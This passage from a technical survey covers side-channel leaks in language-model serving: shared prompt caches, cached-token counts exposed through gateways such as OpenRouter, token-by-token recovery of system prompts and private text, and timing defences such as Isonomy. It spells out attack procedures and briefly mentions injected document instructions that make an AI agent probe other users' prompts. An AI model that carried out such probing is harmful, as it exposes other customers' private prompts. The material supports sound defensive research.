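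A negative result also applies only to the model tested, usually the provider's cheapest. On Microsoft's Azure service, for example, the audit found no caching for GPT-4o mini but did find that the embedding model had a cache shared by all customers.

### From known documents to unknown prompts

The Stanford tests show that an observer can check whether someone has sent a text that the observer already has. Song and colleagues tried this on a more realistic target, a document-summarising application they built on DeepSeek's commercial API. DeepSeek kept a separate cache for each customer, but the application sent all its users' documents through one DeepSeek account, as such applications typically do, so its users shared a cache. An attacker with 200 documents, each 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, tried to tell which ones another user had uploaded. The attack was 89% accurate, with false alarms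 for 5% of the documents.

Some services also have a semantic cache, which stores whole answers and reuses one when a new question is close enough in meaning to an earlier one. A reused answer arrives in milliseconds instead of seconds, and an observer can detect an earlier question this way without knowing its exact wording. In a laboratory test, Song and colleagues looked for requests that linked a particular name with a particular medical condition. One probe detected 81.4% of them and five probes detected 95.4%, but the five probes also wrongly flagged 15.2% of the requests that linked the same name with a different condition.

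Recovering a prompt that the observer has never seen is much harder. The observer usually guesses it one token at a time, using a language model to propose likely next tokens and looking for signs that the server has reused one more token than before. Even for a model with 70 billion parameters, reusing one more token saves less than half a millisecond, which ordinary network delays easily hide. Gu and colleagues tried this on commercial services and could not reliably detect the reuse of a single extra token. Accepting one wrong token ruins the attack, because nothing after it can match.

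On a server of their own, Song and colleagues succeeded in part. They targeted system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before every user's message. They reported a success rate of 89.0%, with an average of 111 requests for each recovered token. That rate is for tokens, not whole prompts. Of 200 target prompts, the 100 best recoveries averaged fewer than 12 tokens, and the longest was 81. The attack depended on several favourable conditions:

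- The attacker was on the same local network as the server.
- The attacker could make the application send the secret prompt again whenever necessary.
- The attacker had a large collection of similar prompts for training the model that made the guesses.
- The attacker could push old entries out of the cache between measurements.

Gu and colleagues thought such attacks were unlikely to threaten real services at the time, but they did not rule out more effective ones.

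*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that didn't require precise timing. SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, moved requests with the longest match in the cache to the front of the queue. The response to a correct guess therefore arrived before the responses to wrong ones, and the attacker only had to watch the order. The success rate was 99% when the attacker knew the template and wanted the details a user had filled in, 98% when the attacker knew those details and wanted the template, and 95% when the attacker knew neither.

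These rates count partial recoveries as successes. With no prior knowledge, the attack recovered 81% of the text on average. With prior knowledge, it also needed far fewer requests. Recovering the token "Frank", from a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 requests without background information and 24 with some. An attacker who knew the template of a prompt for a fitness plan could recover the user's gender, age, weight and height in 60 requests.

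According to Wu and colleagues, the attack works only if stored results stay in memory as long as there is room, customers can tell when the server reuses them, and customers have considerable freedom over the number and settings of their requests. All the experiments ran locally on a single chip, and the success rates came from experiments in which only one simulated user was sending prompts. When more than 200 users shared the chip, the attacker recovered noticeably less of each prompt because the memory filled up too soon. On a public cloud service, the attacker's requests might also never reach the machine that holds the victim's results.

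### Separate caches for separate accounts

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as updating their documentation or no longer sharing caches between organisations. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

In documentation published in 2026, three of the largest providers rule out sharing caches between unrelated customers. OpenAI does not share them between organisations, and Microsoft does not share them between Azure subscriptions. Anthropic also separates them between workspaces within an organisation. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Prompt caching* dates this change to February 5, 2026. According to the current version, it applies to the company's own API and some cloud platforms, while Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service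 still separate caches only by organisation.

These are statements of policy, not measurements. When OpenAI launched prompt caching in 2024, it said that organisations would not share caches, but at about the same time the audit found the shared cache for its embedding model. *From Models to Services*, a November 2026 security review of such services, still uses the audit's 2024 figures for how many commercial providers share caches.

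Inside an organisation, an observer may be able to detect cache hits without timing responses. OpenAI and Anthropic both report the number of cached tokens with each response and charge less for them, so a cache hit also shows up on the bill, which is one of the routes on Lampson's list. If an application passed these figures on to its users, they could see directly what the Stanford researchers had to infer from timings. OpenAI advises developers to give each of their own customers a separate cache key, partly to prevent what it calls "cache-hit probing". In 2024 OpenAI typically deleted cache entries after 5 to 10 minutes without use, but on its newer models they last at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours if the developer pays for it. This gives anyone with access to the same cache more time to probe it.

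Researchers disagree about how much separate caches slow responses. Gu and colleagues expected the slowdown to be small, because strangers rarely send prompts with the same long opening. *CachePrune* (2026), a paper proposing a safer form of sharing, describes the drop in cache hits as drastic. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that giving each user a separate cache raised the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3% to 38.9% on one with 70 billion. The slowdown is probably smaller for the large providers, since they separate caches by organisation or workspace. Most recurring long openings are an application's own instructions, which can stay in one cache as long as all the application's requests come from the same account. Some newer designs try to avoid the slowdown by keeping a common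 cache and hiding the hits.

Separating caches by account protects customers from one another only if each customer has their own account. But companies that resell access to a model often send many customers' prompts through a single account.

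## How resellers of model access reopened the cache leak

A gateway is a service that gives customers one account and one API for many providers' models. According to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026), the large gateway OpenRouter forwards each customer's prompts to providers under its own credentials. A provider therefore sees all of OpenRouter's customers as one organisation.

Suppose Alice and Bob are strangers who each have an OpenRouter account. Alice runs an application that begins every prompt with 4,000 tokens of confidential instructions. When OpenRouter forwards one of these prompts, the provider stores its results for the instructions in the cache that belongs to OpenRouter's account. Bob has found what may be a leaked copy of the instructions. To check whether it is genuine, he sends it through his own OpenRouter account. OpenRouter forwards it under the same credentials it used for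 Alice's prompt, so the provider finds the match and reuses the stored results. Bob can infer that another customer is using exactly this text.

If Alice and Bob had each used the provider directly, their prompts would have been cached separately. The provider has still kept its promise not to share a cache between organisations.

### Six configurations

Fahey tested this between 12 November and 8 December 2025. He followed the Stanford audit's method, playing both victim and attacker and using the same statistical test and threshold. He also recorded the number of cached tokens that some providers report with each response.

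He reached each provider directly, through OpenRouter's default route, and through OpenRouter with the customer's own provider credentials ("bring your own key"). He tested each route both with a single account as attacker and victim and with two separate accounts. Each of the six configurations had 250 pairs of probes. In each pair, one probe was a new random prompt of 4,096 tokens, and the other shared its first 3,891 tokens with a prompt the victim had just sent.

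These are the results with two separate accounts:

| Provider and model | Direct access | OpenRouter's default route | OpenRouter with customers' own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq, gpt-oss-20b | No sharing detected | Cached-token count showed sharing, timing test did not | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks, Qwen3 8B | No sharing detected | Timing test showed sharing | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | No sharing detected | 4.8% of probes reported a hit, timing test showed nothing | No sharing detected |

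The last column shows that forwarding alone does not cause the leak, because requests with customers' own keys still pass through OpenRouter's software. The most likely cause is the shared credentials.

### The cached-token count

At Groq, every response that included a count reported a hit covering more than 90% of the matching text. An observer who read that count would have had an advantage close to 1. With timing alone, the advantage would have been only about 0.17 with the best possible cut-off, based on the published p-value (0.0017). The same calculation gives 0.15 for direct access to Groq, where the count showed no sharing. Groq's delays could even mislead an observer, since cache hits took longer on average (0.77 seconds) than misses (0.46 seconds) when Fahey used one account directly.

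The count is harmless as long as everyone sharing an account trusts everyone else. A gateway that passes it on gives each customer precise information about a cache that strangers also fill. *Prompt Caching*, a page in OpenRouter's current documentation, states that every response includes the count.

Fireworks returned no count on the default route, so timing was the only available signal there. The best timing cut-off gave an advantage of about 0.36.

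The OpenAI effect was small. Only 12 of 250 probes (4.8%) registered hits, far below the majority Fahey required for a positive result. He still counted this as sharing, reasonably, because random prompts do not match by accident, but an observer who sent one probe would have had an advantage of only about 0.05. When a single OpenRouter account played both roles, more than half of the probes registered hits, so something kept most of the two accounts' requests apart. OpenRouter may have spread its customers over several sets of credentials, or their requests may have reached different machines.

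Fahey tested only one model per provider, and the study cannot show which part of OpenRouter's system caused customers to share a cache. Using a customer's own key changes who owns the account, but it may also change the capacity and route a request uses.

### Four requests instead of five hundred

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, looked for the exact point at which a gateway stops distinguishing between customers. They used the cached-token count instead of response times. In 380 of their older measurements, delays separated cache hits from misses barely better than chance.

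Their test takes four requests. P is a long random prompt that nobody has used before, and P′ is another one, unrelated to it.

1. Alice sends P.
2. Bob sends P.
3. Alice sends P again.
4. Bob sends P′.

The result is a list of the four cached-token counts. If Alice and Bob share a cache, the list is [0, h, h, 0], where h is the number of tokens reused. The first zero confirms that P was new. Bob's h reveals the leak, since only Alice had sent P before him. The zero for P′ shows that the service doesn't report cached tokens for every prompt. This check is needed because one route to a Grok model reported about 160 cached tokens for a new prompt.

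If the two have separate caches, the result is [0, 0, h, 0]. The h from Alice's second request shows that the provider stored P and could still find it, so Bob's zero means he could not reach it. If her second request also returned zero, the provider might not have cached anything, so Sun and colleagues recorded the test as inconclusive. The Stanford audit had no such check on its negative results.

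The researchers tested five open-source gateways (NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API) with two customers behind one set of credentials. They found the leak in all five, with both OpenAI and Anthropic. With OpenAI, the counts were [0, 1408, 1408, 0] every time, which suggests that the low rate in Fahey's test came from how OpenRouter distributed requests rather than from any protection at OpenAI.

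None of the five gateways chooses credentials by customer unless its operator configures it to. Three of them choose a credential separately for each request. Buying more credentials for one of those three to keep customers apart instead spreads each customer's prompts over more caches.

Even a gateway designed to preserve the customer's identity can lose it. Sub2API uses separate code for different providers' request formats. The code for Grok gave each customer a separate cache label, and the test was negative. The general code for OpenAI's format passed on whatever label the customer supplied, and when Alice and Bob supplied the same one, the test was positive. In another experiment, one gateway kept the customers apart but forwarded their requests to a second gateway, which merged the customers again by replacing their labels with its own.

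### How much of OpenRouter's traffic

For OpenRouter itself, Sun and colleagues selected the 28 eligible closed chat models that appeared in its daily top 50 between 26 July and 1 August 2026, before they knew any results. Twelve models had at least one route on which one account could read cache entries written by another. One model tested negative, 11 were inconclusive and four were not tested. The surviving records cover 156 requests, which cost about 66 cents.

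The 12 models carried 33.7% of the tokens sent to the 28 models and 7.1% of all OpenRouter's traffic. These figures measure the affected models' popularity, not the share of requests exposed. A model counts as positive if a single route leaked, and the researchers used only one pair of accounts, when another pair might have been given different credentials. The 12 out of 28 is not a failure rate either, because only 13 models produced a clear answer.

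On one route, the researchers repeated Fahey's comparison. Bob could read Alice's entries in all five trials on the default route, and in none of five when each had their own provider key. These results also rule out a single cache shared by all of that provider's customers, which Gu and colleagues had found at seven providers in 2024, because such a cache would have leaked with separate keys too.

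### Recovering unknown text

So far Bob has only checked for text he already had. Sun and colleagues also recovered text that the attacking account did not know, in a single controlled trial through a commercial gateway to a Grok model. A victim account sent about 960 known words followed by eight secret ones. The attacker knew the four candidates for each secret word, so there were 4⁸ = 65,536 possibilities.

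The attacker sent the known words plus one candidate for the next word. A wrong candidate matched the stored prompt only up to the end of the known words, so the returned count was 1,126. The correct candidate, "bone", raised it to 1,127. The attacker then added "bone" to the known text and moved on to the next position.

Because each probe also enters the cache, a wrong candidate looks correct if the attacker sends it twice. The researchers therefore sent each candidate only once after the victim's text, and compared its count with the count for another text of the same length that the victim had never sent. The attack got all eight words right in 128 requests. When the researchers repeated the procedure without the victim, no candidate stood out. Including the victim's own requests and this repeat, the total was 258 requests.

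Several things had to go right:

- The service had to report the count to the exact token. Of 11 Grok models on one gateway, only one did so consistently, and two reported blocks of 128.
- Every request had to reach a machine that still held the victim's entry. In two runs with eight candidates per position, the right word stood out at all seven positions tested, but one request in each run missed the cache and the procedure stopped.
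- The list of candidates had to contain the right word.
- The attacker needed enough requests. Sun and colleagues estimate about 68,000 for a cryptocurrency wallet's 12-word recovery phrase, whose words come from a public list of 2,048, and twice that with all the controls.

They report finding no stable commercial setting in which they could extract arbitrary text. OpenAI's current design should make extraction harder still. On its models from GPT-5.6 onwards, a match can end only at certain boundaries, such as the end of a message, so an attacker would have to guess everything up to the next boundary at once.

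A minimum length for cached prompts is less of an obstacle to attackers than it seems, because coding agents put long public instructions before the user's private request. Sun and colleagues examined 17 sets of these instructions from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all were longer than the usual minimum of 1,024 tokens. An attacker can therefore start with known text that already exceeds the minimum and add guesses about the private request.

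### More customers than caches

A gateway could open a separate provider account for each customer. But if it has more customers than the number of separate caches the provider will supply, at least two customers must share a cache.

D is often small. Customers have to ask OpenAI for additional organisations. At Anthropic, each workspace has its own cache. Sun and colleagues put the limit at 100 workspaces per organisation in August 2026, but Anthropic's *Workspaces* now gives a default of 1,000, which customers can ask to raise. OpenRouter reports more than 10 million users. If it divided them evenly among 1,000 workspaces, each would hold more than 10,000 users.

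The higher limit helps smaller gateways more. With 5,000 customers spread evenly over 100 workspaces, the chance that Alice and Bob share one is 49/4,999, or about 1%. With 1,000 workspaces, it is 4/4,999, or about 0.08%. But a hit in a smaller group reveals more about its source, because Bob would know that the text came from one of four other customers rather than one of 49.

Some gateways, such as Sub2API, can distribute access from consumer subscriptions. These subscriptions cannot be divided into workspaces, so everyone using the same one shares a cache.

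### Who is responsible

The provider sees all of OpenRouter's traffic as coming from one organisation, and sharing a cache within an organisation is documented behaviour. OpenRouter only forwards requests and may not know how each provider's cache works. Fahey calls this a gap in shared responsibility and thinks neither side may notice the problem without testing for it.

The gap is real, but only the gateway knows that Alice and Bob are different customers, and its customers have no contract with the provider. The gateway is also the one that can warn them about the leak, but it can't create more separate caches than the provider allows.

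Fahey first told OpenRouter about the problem on 14 November 2025 and sent it a draft of his paper on 12 December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to his code, but did not respond after he sent the invitation. It does not appear to have replied publicly to either study.

OpenRouter published its clearest public position on provider caches three weeks before the report. In *Is Implicit Caching Prompt Retention?*, a post on OpenRouter's blog, Clark (2025) asks whether a provider that caches prompts automatically can still claim to retain no data. Clark says it can, because the cache holds numerical results for a short time and, as far as OpenRouter could verify, no text. This addresses the risk of someone obtaining the stored data, but Bob never sees that data and only needs to learn that the provider found a match.

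OpenRouter's current documentation explains at length how to get more cache hits, but not whether customers share a provider's cache. OpenRouter does separate customers in its own cache, where it reuses a stored answer only for requests made with the same API key, according to its *Response caching* page. It also sends one provider, Z.AI, a key derived from the customer's account to improve the hit rate. So OpenRouter can already tell a provider which requests come from the same account.

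### Carrying the customer's identity to the cache

Sun and colleagues propose a rule for every route a request might take, including retries and back-up providers. Either the customer must have a separate account or workspace that the provider enforces, or every cache lookup and write must include a label derived from the customer's identity. The gateway should refuse to use any route where it cannot guarantee this.

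The gateway has to create the label itself, because Bob could copy Alice's if customers chose their own. Under the proposal, the gateway computes the label from the customer's identity and a secret that customers do not have, and overwrites any label they supply. The researchers tried this on NewAPI with OpenAI as the provider. Bob could read Alice's entries in all three trials when he forged her label, and in none of three when the gateway computed it. Alice could still reuse her own entries every time.

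The counting argument also doesn't apply to labels, because a gateway can create any number of them. But the provider has to enforce them, and none of the providers that Sun and colleagues measured guaranteed this. Among other providers, Fireworks accepts an "isolation key" that forces separate caches even for identical prompts, and W&B has a similar field.

OpenAI's cache keys are harder to assess. OpenAI says they separate "cache accounting", and adds in *Prompt cache diagnostics* that a changed key can be reported as a miss "without a physical cache miss". The count and the bill may therefore show a miss even though the server reused the stored work. That would close the channel in the count, but a faster response could still reveal the hit. The NewAPI experiment can't resolve this because it measured only the count.

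Giving each customer a completely separate cache is expensive when customers' prompts have a lot in common. Sun and colleagues added the public instructions of five coding agents to the start of 5,713 requests from real chatbot conversations and calculated the cost of the input. Separate caches cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as one shared cache, mainly because each customer had to pay to store the same instructions.

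Their cheaper design shares the public instructions and adds the customer's label just before the first private token. This raised the estimated cost by only 1.7% to 2.5%, and no customer could detect another's private text. Bob could still discover that someone uses a particular coding agent, but that is rarely a secret. The estimate assumes that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and that storing them costs a quarter more than that normal price. It includes only token prices, so it leaves out the requests lost when the gateway refuses an unsafe route.

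The design depends on the gateway's operator marking the public text correctly. One mistake, such as leaving a customer's name in a template, would put private text back into the shared cache. *Isonomy* (2026) avoids sorting text into public and private by treating each request as a separate party, while still letting all requests reuse the same stored work.

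## Hiding a cache hit without giving up the cache

Isonomy keeps one cache for all users but delays any response that would reveal a cache hit by arriving early. When Bob's prompt begins with text that Alice sent, the server uses the stored results but holds his response until it would have been ready without them. Bob sees the same delay as he would for a cache miss, and the hardware can serve other users in the meantime.

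Bowen Sun and Chaowei Xiao published the design in November 2026. Both also worked on KeyPooling, the study that tested gateways. *Isonomy* treats each request as unrelated to every other unless a customer puts several requests, such as the turns of a conversation, in one sharing group. Separating accounts would be simpler, but it wouldn't protect a reseller's customers who share an account, or a customer whose key someone has stolen. It also wouldn't stop hidden instructions in a document from making an AI agent probe for other prompts in the same account.

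The cached-token count and the bill are also the same as for a miss, so Bob pays full price for the text that matched Alice's and gets his response no sooner. Sun and Xiao (2026) prove in *Where the Savings Go* that no defence can avoid this. If customers can't tell whether their text matched someone else's, they can't benefit from a match, because any benefit they noticed would reveal the match. Only the provider gains, by serving more customers with the same hardware.

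### The run that never happens

To release a response at the right time, the system has to know when it would have been ready without the cache hit. Isonomy's designers call the hypothetical, slower run of the same request its "miss twin". The system can't measure how long the twin takes because it never runs.

It is also hard to tell which machine the twin would have run on. A large service has copies of the model on many machines, each with its own queue and cache, and a router that tends to send a request to a machine already holding the start of its prompt. Suppose machine 1 holds Alice's document and has a two-second queue, while machine 2 is idle. Bob's correct guess goes to machine 1, but a wrong guess would have gone to machine 2. If the service calculates the release time from machine 1's queue plus the time needed to read the document, the result will be wrong. In tests on eight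 machines, 78% of the reused tokens belonged to requests whose twins would have run on a different machine.

Isonomy's router therefore makes two decisions. It first picks the twin's machine by applying the usual routing rule while ignoring everything cached outside the request's own sharing group, so the choice is the same whether or not there is a hit. It may then send the real request to the machine that holds the text, but the queue on the twin's machine still determines the release time.

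The designers also tried a version that timed the release by the machine that actually ran the request. Probes detected hits with an advantage of about 0.4 when a second machine had just rejoined the cluster with almost nothing to do, but they detected nothing under steady load. This flaw may show only when queues differ sharply between machines.

### When a response may leave

Let Y_h be the time at which the first token is ready on a hit, and Y_m the time on a miss. Let Z_h and Z_m be the times at which the system releases it. A token can't leave before it exists, so Z_h ≥ Y_h and Z_m ≥ Y_m. The defence is ε-secure for a request if

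TV(Z_h, Z_m) ≤ ε,

given all the information that is the same in both cases. This limits an observer's advantage from one probe to ε. Later probes matter less, because the first one fills the cache.

Suppose a hit is ready after 100, 120 or 140 milliseconds and a miss after 300, 350 or 400, with each time equally likely. Without protection the advantage is 1. Delaying every hit by the average difference, 230 milliseconds, only reduces the advantage to 2/3, because hits then leave at 330, 350 or 370 and only 350 also occurs among the misses.

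Matching the times by rank works better. The fastest hit leaves at 300, the middle one at 350 and the slowest at 400. Hits and misses then have the same distribution, so the advantage is 0, and no miss is delayed.

Now suppose the slowest hit takes 420 milliseconds, perhaps because it was stuck in a queue, so the system can't release it at 400. If the system releases it at 420, an observer who sees that time knows it was a hit, which gives an advantage of 1/3. To hide this hit completely, the system has to hold the slowest miss until 420 as well. The release times become 300, 350 and 420, the later of the hit and miss times at each rank.

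The general rule uses quantiles. Let F_h⁻¹(u) be the time by which a fraction u of hits are ready, F_m⁻¹(u) the same for misses, and Q⁻¹(u) the same for a common distribution of release times. Q can hide hits perfectly if and only if

Q⁻¹(u) ≥ max{F_h⁻¹(u), F_m⁻¹(u)} for every u between 0 and 1.

This condition is called dominance. If hits are faster than misses at every rank, Q can be the distribution of misses. A single deadline for all requests would also satisfy the condition, but it would need to be as late as the slowest miss on the busiest machine, so everyone would wait longer.

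### Predicting the missing time

Isonomy has two ways of finding the twin's time. The prediction mode estimates it.

A machine reads prompts in steps. Each step processes a batch of tokens from one or more requests, up to a limit (2,048 tokens in the tests). A step's duration depends mainly on the number of tokens and how far into their prompts they are. The router can reconstruct the steps the twin would have gone through from the requests it sent to the twin's machine. It estimates each step's duration with a formula fitted in advance, with a typical error of just over 2 milliseconds, and adds the durations to get a predicted ready time B.

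Matching by rank, as in the example, would require very accurate knowledge of both distributions. If ready times vary by 10 to 30 milliseconds around their predictions, a systematic error of 1 to 4 milliseconds is enough to raise the advantage to 0.05. The prediction mode instead draws a random earliest release time, V = B + γ, in the same way for hits and misses. It holds a response until V if the response is ready earlier, and otherwise sends it immediately. Random delays also protect differentially private queries, but in that setting they have to cover a known maximum difference rather than the error in a prediction.

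The distribution of γ is chosen to make the leak exactly ε. Let F(r) be the probability that a miss is ready no later than r after its predicted time. The system draws γ so that the probability of γ ≤ r is

G(r) = ε / (1 − F(r)),

starting at the median of F and ending at the point that only a fraction ε of misses exceed. A hit that is ready early leaves by r with probability G(r). A miss leaves by r only if V has passed and the response is ready, which has probability F(r)G(r). The difference is G(r)(1 − F(r)) = ε for every r in the range.

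With ε = 0.01, as in the tests, a hit is therefore one percentage point more likely than a miss to have been released by any given moment in that range. A fixed release time at the end of the range would leak just as little, but a random release time shortened the wait by 12 to 17%.

This proof works only if every hit is ready before the earliest possible release. Very short hits don't save enough time to guarantee that, and Isonomy has only a weaker bound for them. A hit on another machine might also finish too late. The router uses such a hit only if it covers at least 1,024 tokens and should finish some margin ahead of the twin. Otherwise it gives up the hit and computes the whole prompt on the twin's machine.

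### Letting other requests fill the gap

The execution mode imitates the slower run. When Bob's request hits the cache, the scheduler queues a virtual request with as many token positions as the hit skipped. It uses those positions to read the prompts of other customers' waiting requests if they fit, and fills the rest with dummy tokens. Each step then takes about as long as it would have in the slower run. The system sends Bob's response when the virtual request finishes.

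Few waiting requests fit in the gaps. In one workload, dummy tokens made up 39% of everything the machines computed, and useful work in the gaps made up only 10%. The mode reached 48% of the throughput of unprotected sharing, not much better than the 38% without any reuse. When each conversation was its own sharing group, there were fewer hits to hide, so dummy tokens fell to 4% and throughput matched unprotected sharing.

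Filling the gap also lets some requests jump the queue. An attacker could follow a probe with a "bait" request of the right size and see whether it finishes early. Isonomy's designers tried this attack and measured an advantage of at most 0.027.

To test for noninterference, they also ran the scheduler twice on the same simulated arrivals, once with the hit and once without. When only dummy tokens filled the gaps, no response differed between the two runs in any of 12,673 scenarios. When real requests filled the gaps, the protected response came later in the hit case in 28 of 9,673 scenarios. Most of these 28 came from exact ties in arrival times, which did not occur in the real runs whose logs the designers examined.

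### The requests behind a hit

Both modes hold back only the response to the request that hit the cache. But a hit also shortens the wait for the requests behind it in the queue. Sun and Xiao measured this on an idle machine running vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. A 1,024-token hit made all 16 requests queued behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner.

An attacker can therefore surround a probe with requests that need little computation and time those requests instead of the probe. On one machine running at up to half its capacity, a single probe of this kind detected texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98. Defences that disguised only the request that hit the cache did not stop the attack. It also worked across two and four machines, but only for texts of 4,096 tokens or more, and with an advantage as low as 0.66 in some harder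 settings.

Isonomy is thus meant only for services where customers can't detect one another's load. Its designers devised a test for this that any customer can run without using anyone else's data. In each trial, the tester randomly gives request A either a very long new prompt or one of only 64 tokens. The tester also sends four short requests just before A and 16 just after it, all within a few hundredths of a second. If load is visible, the short requests should take longer when A's prompt is long. A's own delay serves as a control, since a long prompt should certainly slow A itself.

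The test covered Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The long prompts had about 98,000 tokens for the OpenAI and Google models and 131,000 for the Anthropic model.

| Service | Trials | Advantage from A's own delay | Advantage from a request just after A | 95% upper bound for that request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3,000 | 0.997 | −0.004 | 0.019 |
| OpenAI | 400 | 0.793 | −0.010 | 0.037 |
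| Gemini | 384 | 0.992 | −0.010 | 0.035 |

An estimate can be slightly negative because the designers chose the cut-off on one half of the data and scored it on the other. The long prompt delayed its own response by 0.4 to 1.4 seconds but had no detectable effect on the requests sent just after it. All three upper bounds were within the range that noise alone would produce.

The test doesn't include a cache hit, so applying its results to the cache takes one more step. The advantage a neighbouring request gives in telling a hit from a miss is at most the sum of its advantages in telling each from no request. If the long prompt is at least as noticeable as both a hit and a miss, that sum is at most twice the largest upper bound in the table, or 0.074.

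That limit applies to one neighbouring request. For all 16 combined, the upper bounds rose to as much as 0.17 in the smaller runs, mainly because there were too few trials to rule out a weaker effect. The providers also chose which machines handled the requests, and many of the short ones may never have been on the same machine as A. In another experiment, all the requests began with the same cached text, because OpenAI sends such requests to a machine that holds that text. This again showed no effect, but with only about 196 trials per service, the upper bounds reached 0.14.

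The results are reassuring about ordinary customers of three very large services. They provide little evidence about an attacker who waits until traffic is low or finds a way to reach a particular machine, and none about a company running the same software on a few of its own machines.

### How well Isonomy hid the hits

The designers tested Isonomy on two, four and eight machines, each running Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on one Nvidia L40S chip. A victim sent a long text, and shortly afterwards another account sent a probe that began with either that text or a different one of the same length.

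Without protection, probes for a 16,384-token text had an advantage of 0.98 on two machines and 0.93 on eight. With Isonomy, the advantage was at most 0.07 in either mode. The 0.07 figure came from fewer than 300 probes of each kind and had an upper bound of 0.175, so the true value could be noticeably larger or zero.

The evidence is stronger for 7,168-token texts, which the designers tested with thousands of probes. An observer's advantage in detecting hits was 0.17 to 0.21 without the defence. With it, the advantage was within 0.01 of zero, and no upper bound exceeded 0.045. In the prediction mode, even an observer who knew the system's prediction of the twin's time, which customers never see, could not detect these hits. The tests with 2,048-token texts provide little evidence about the defence, because queueing hid those hits even without it.

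All these probes timed only their own responses. Timing neighbouring requests works on small laboratory systems, and Isonomy's test cluster resembles those, so 0.07 is not an upper limit for an attacker who uses that method.

In Isonomy's prediction mode, two fully loaded machines kept 98.4% of the throughput of unprotected sharing, compared with 94.5% using separate caches for each account. When customers of different accounts often sent the same documents, the figures were 97.7% and 80.2%. Isonomy can outperform separate caches despite its stricter rule because it still reuses work across accounts.

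This makes customers wait longer. On average, the prediction mode delayed hits by 0.34 seconds and misses by 0.02 seconds. Compared with unprotected sharing, the added safety may also reduce throughput more at a larger scale. In a simulation representing 4,096 machines, the prediction mode kept about 85% of the throughput.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some parts of the network, so the time a step takes depends on the text's content as well as its length. On one such model, the execution mode at first leaked almost as much as an unprotected system, with an advantage of 0.71 to 0.87 at light load, because the dummy tokens used different parts of the network from the text they replaced. When the designers filled the gaps with the skipped text itself, the advantage fell to 0.034 or less.

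### What rival defences leave visible

Selective sharing lets users share a cache entry only if its content doesn't appear to be private. SafeKV, the system in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, first treats every new entry as private. It then uses pattern rules to find items such as email addresses, a small language model to check for less obvious personal information, and the main model to settle doubtful cases. Entries that pass become available to everyone. If someone later uses an entry in a suspicious way, SafeKV makes it private again.

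The SafeKV paper reports that the system blocked over 94% of attempts to detect sensitive text, with up to 2.66 times the throughput of the isolation methods tested. The classifier can still expose private text by mistake. Even without a mistake, SafeKV would share the annual report in the earlier example because it contains no private information, and the rival could still discover that another customer had sent it.

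CacheSolidarity tracks which customers reuse cached text, without examining what the text says. Suppose Alice sends a form letter with her details, and Bob later sends the same letter with his. The system detects the reuse and flags the point where the two prompts diverge. From then on, a third customer can reuse the letter but not Alice's details. The first reuse is unprotected, so an attacker who guesses Alice's full text before anyone else has triggered the flag gets a response as fast as any other cache hit.

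Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity* (previously titled *PrefixWall*), acknowledge this gap and a second one for secrets at the start of a prompt. In their simulated attacks on four collections of real prompts, the attacker recovered the secret on the first try in about 3% of cases. They measured overall protection at 96.1%, close to the 97.0% for their own reconstruction of SafeKV. They also report up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than with a separate cache for each user. But Sun and Xiao found that the flags open a new channel, which they could read with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

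Mirage is closer to Isonomy because it delays responses and keeps using the cache. It counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive opening. The first gets a response at normal speed. A second soon after triggers a lockdown, in which Mirage holds every response to that user's requests with the same opening until nearly all cache misses would have been ready. An attacker with several verified accounts would get one undelayed guess from each.

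Yan and Zhang (2026) report that *Mirage* cut the success rate of one attack from 92.4% to 0.2%. A legitimate first visit took 150 milliseconds, compared with 418 milliseconds during an attack. In their tests, Mirage could handle about 1.6 times as many requests as separate caches. They estimate the attacker's remaining advantage during a lockdown at about 0.06 and do not claim to hide the first guess. A provider can hide it by delaying the first visit too, but then every legitimate user of a sensitive opening has to wait.

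The Isonomy paper tested CacheSolidarity and replayed Mirage's delays on recorded traffic from two machines. The table gives the 95% upper bounds on the attacker's advantage for 7,168-token texts.

| Defence | First probe | Later probes | Average added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | – | – |
| CacheSolidarity | 0.262 | 0.052 | Not given |
| Mirage | 0.257 | 0.029 | 1.60 s if it delays everything |
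| Isonomy, prediction mode | 0.021 | – | 0.17 s |

These comparisons come from the designers of a competing system, who had to choose some of Mirage's settings themselves. The comparisons also reflect a different idea of the threat. Pennas and colleagues, like Yan and Zhang, mostly want to stop an attacker from reconstructing an unknown secret, which usually takes many guesses, so one unprotected guess does little harm. Isonomy also protects against an attacker who already has the text and only wants to know whether someone else has sent it, which the first probe can reveal.

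Separate caches are still useful. Pennas and colleagues call full isolation the only reliable choice for anyone who needs absolute security. Sun and Xiao also recommend separate caches for parties that don't trust one another. They prove that one machine could in principle hide hits completely, even from neighbouring requests, but under heavy load it would have to slow down every step that might contain a hit.

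## Encrypted conversations whose packet sizes and timing reveal the topic

Unlike an attacker who probes a cache, someone who can watch a user's network connection doesn't have to send any requests. An internet provider, the operator of a café's Wi-Fi or a government agency can record the traffic between a user and a chatbot. Encryption stops them from reading it, but they can still see the size, direction and timing of every packet, the unit in which networks carry data. Researchers have used this information to recover parts of responses and, more reliably, to identify what a conversation was about.

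### Why encryption preserves length

Chat services protect their connections with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that browsers use for secure websites. The ciphers in common use with TLS combine each byte of a message with one byte of a secret, random-looking stream. Nobody can read the result without the key, but it has as many bytes as the original. TLS also attaches a code of fixed length that lets the receiver detect tampering. Leaving compression aside, Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) gives the relationship as

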